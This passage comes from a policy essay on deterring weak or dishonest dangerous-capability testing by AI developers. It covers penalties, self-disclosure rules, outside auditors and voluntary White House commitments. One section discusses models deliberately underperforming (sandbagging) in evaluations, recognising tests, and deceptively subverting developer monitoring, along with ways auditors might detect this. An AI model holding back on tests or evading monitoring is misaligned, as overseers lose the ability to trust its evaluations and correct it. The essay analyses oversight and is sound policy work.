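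The ban would not cover Developer A anyway, because it applies only to frontier developers, so a band would need its own rule against false statements. That rule should cover the description of the test as well as the score, so that a developer that reports ten attempts per task after allowing only one has clearly broken the law.

California's fines are far too low to deter cheating in the example. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. At $1 million, a developer would save money by cheating even if it were certain to be fined. Harrington's scheme would not fix this. Even if officials audited every closely watched developer every time, and 5% of the others, a developer would be willing to spend at most about $6.9 million to comply, which is less than the $10 million cost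 of crossing the line. The state could charge several violations at once, and a developer might fear the scandal more than the fine. But a legislature that wants audits to deter weak testing has to set the penalty high enough that cheating doesn't save money.

### Letting developers correct weak tests

Regulators should not fine developers that tested weakly by mistake. The EPA has long reduced penalties for factories that find and report their own violations. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) describes the EPA's policy, which required a factory to disclose a violation within 21 days of finding it and correct it within 60. The factory still owed whatever it had saved by breaking the rule, so it could not profit by violating first and confessing later. About 1,500 facilities disclosed violations in 2005. The EPA completely waived the penalty in 97% of the cases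 from 2001 to 2005 for which penalty records exist.

A band could include a similar rule. If a developer reported 18 passes and later learned, perhaps from a customer, that better tools raised the score to 26, it could file a correction within three weeks without a penalty. It would then take on the duties that apply above the threshold, so it would no longer benefit from the original mistake.

Stafford's model adds self-reporting to Harrington's two groups and assumes that the regulator goes easier on firms that report themselves. Firms then look harder for accidental violations and disclose more of them. Under reasonable conditions, however, disclosure can replace deliberate compliance, because a firm can use its disclosures to stay out of the closely watched group while it breaks other rules on purpose. Early research on the EPA's policy found that most disclosures concerned paperwork.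 An AI office should therefore not make an audit less likely just because a developer has corrected a few small errors.

### Outside auditors

Most companies have little independent internal checking. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of 12 developers a score of zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. These scores measure what companies promise in their published policies, so some may do more in practice.

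California's law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, and to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. A developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable, describing a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and public bodies then verify the claims. But they agree that California needs to strengthen the organisations that carry out evaluations. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028.

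The EU's Code goes further. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exception could reward weak testing, because developers show similarity partly through comparable benchmark scores. A model that scored low because its developer put little effort into testing could look safe enough to avoid the outside evaluation that would have exposed the weak testing.

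In the United States, the most immediate change is voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House that promised independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as keeping the country on a path of self-regulation. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. Each company agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

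By the same date, the companies are to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

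"Monitor model safety" could mean rerunning dangerous-capability tests with full access to the model, or it could mean reading the company's own reports. Only rerunning the tests would reliably catch weak testing. The auditors' independence also matters. The EU Code counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. An auditor that relies on one developer for most of its income would struggle to meet that standard.

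In the worked example, an auditor deters cheating only if its findings cause the developer a loss. An auditor that reports to the company's board may improve careless testing but would do little to deter a board that wanted low scores. A state could change this cheaply by requiring any developer in the band that already employs an auditor to attach the auditor's view of the developer's elicitation to the test summary. That would not help with smaller firms such as Developer C, which are not part of the accord.

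METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report revealed how close one of the company's private indicators came to the threshold, which shows what outside checking can add. Anthropic had not hidden the figure from METR, so the case is not evidence of sandbagging.

### Models that hold back

Researchers have seen models deliberately underperform in controlled experiments, mostly ones designed to give the model a reason to. It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary safety tests. Models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. A model that can recognise a test has one of the abilities it would need to underperform deliberately, though it won't necessarily do so.

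Auditors can sometimes detect sandbagging. The EU Code lists several general checks on evaluation quality, including repeating the evaluation under different conditions and inspecting the model's outputs in detail. A model that does well on ordinary biology but oddly badly on the dangerous parts would deserve a closer look. However, no method appears to let an auditor rule out hidden ability, so a clean result should count as some evidence of safety but not as proof.

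A wide band does not protect against sandbagging. A guard band allows for random errors of a known size, but a model that holds back could score 10, far below any sensible floor, when its true ability is 40. A floor set in compute has an advantage because a model cannot reduce the number of operations its developer used to train it, so the state would still get a notice about the model, though the test summary might be wrong.

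A law that punishes only statements a developer knows to be false could also discourage developers from checking whether a model is hiding its abilities. A developer that investigates and finds signs of hidden ability has to report them and may cross the threshold, while one that never investigates can report the low score in good faith. The law should instead require developers to state what they did to check for underperformance, and treat "none" as an acceptable but visible answer.

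The EU Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. California's statute may cover some cases too. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a frontier model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A model deliberately failing a biology test might meet that definition, though no court or agency seems to have decided whether it would. If it did, the developer would have 15 days to report it.

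### Developers that acted on bad results

The worked example assumes developers care only about money, but several have behaved better than that. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI could have run easier tests or released the model anyway. Google also published its own alerts, and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research.

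These companies have reasons beyond the law to be honest. A dangerous release could ruin them, their employees might resign or go to the press, and many of their testers care whether the results are accurate. Such a developer stands to lose much more from weak testing than the expected fine, so an audit rate of 5% might be enough.

The known cases overstate how honest developers are in general, because the public hears about bad results that companies chose to act on and seldom about tests that nobody ran. The cases also come from three of the most closely watched companies in the industry, whereas a developer about to cross a threshold for the first time has less reputation to protect and, in the example, $10 million to save.

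The companies were also applying thresholds they had set themselves. OpenAI could decide what followed from a bad alignment test, and Google could move an alert threshold if it judged the risk acceptable. If a bad score automatically triggered the full legal duties, the people who design the tests would face more pressure to produce good scores. A band set by compute avoids most of this pressure in the American states. Developer A would have to provide the same notice and summary whether its model passed 10 hacking tasks or 40, so it would gain little from a weak test.
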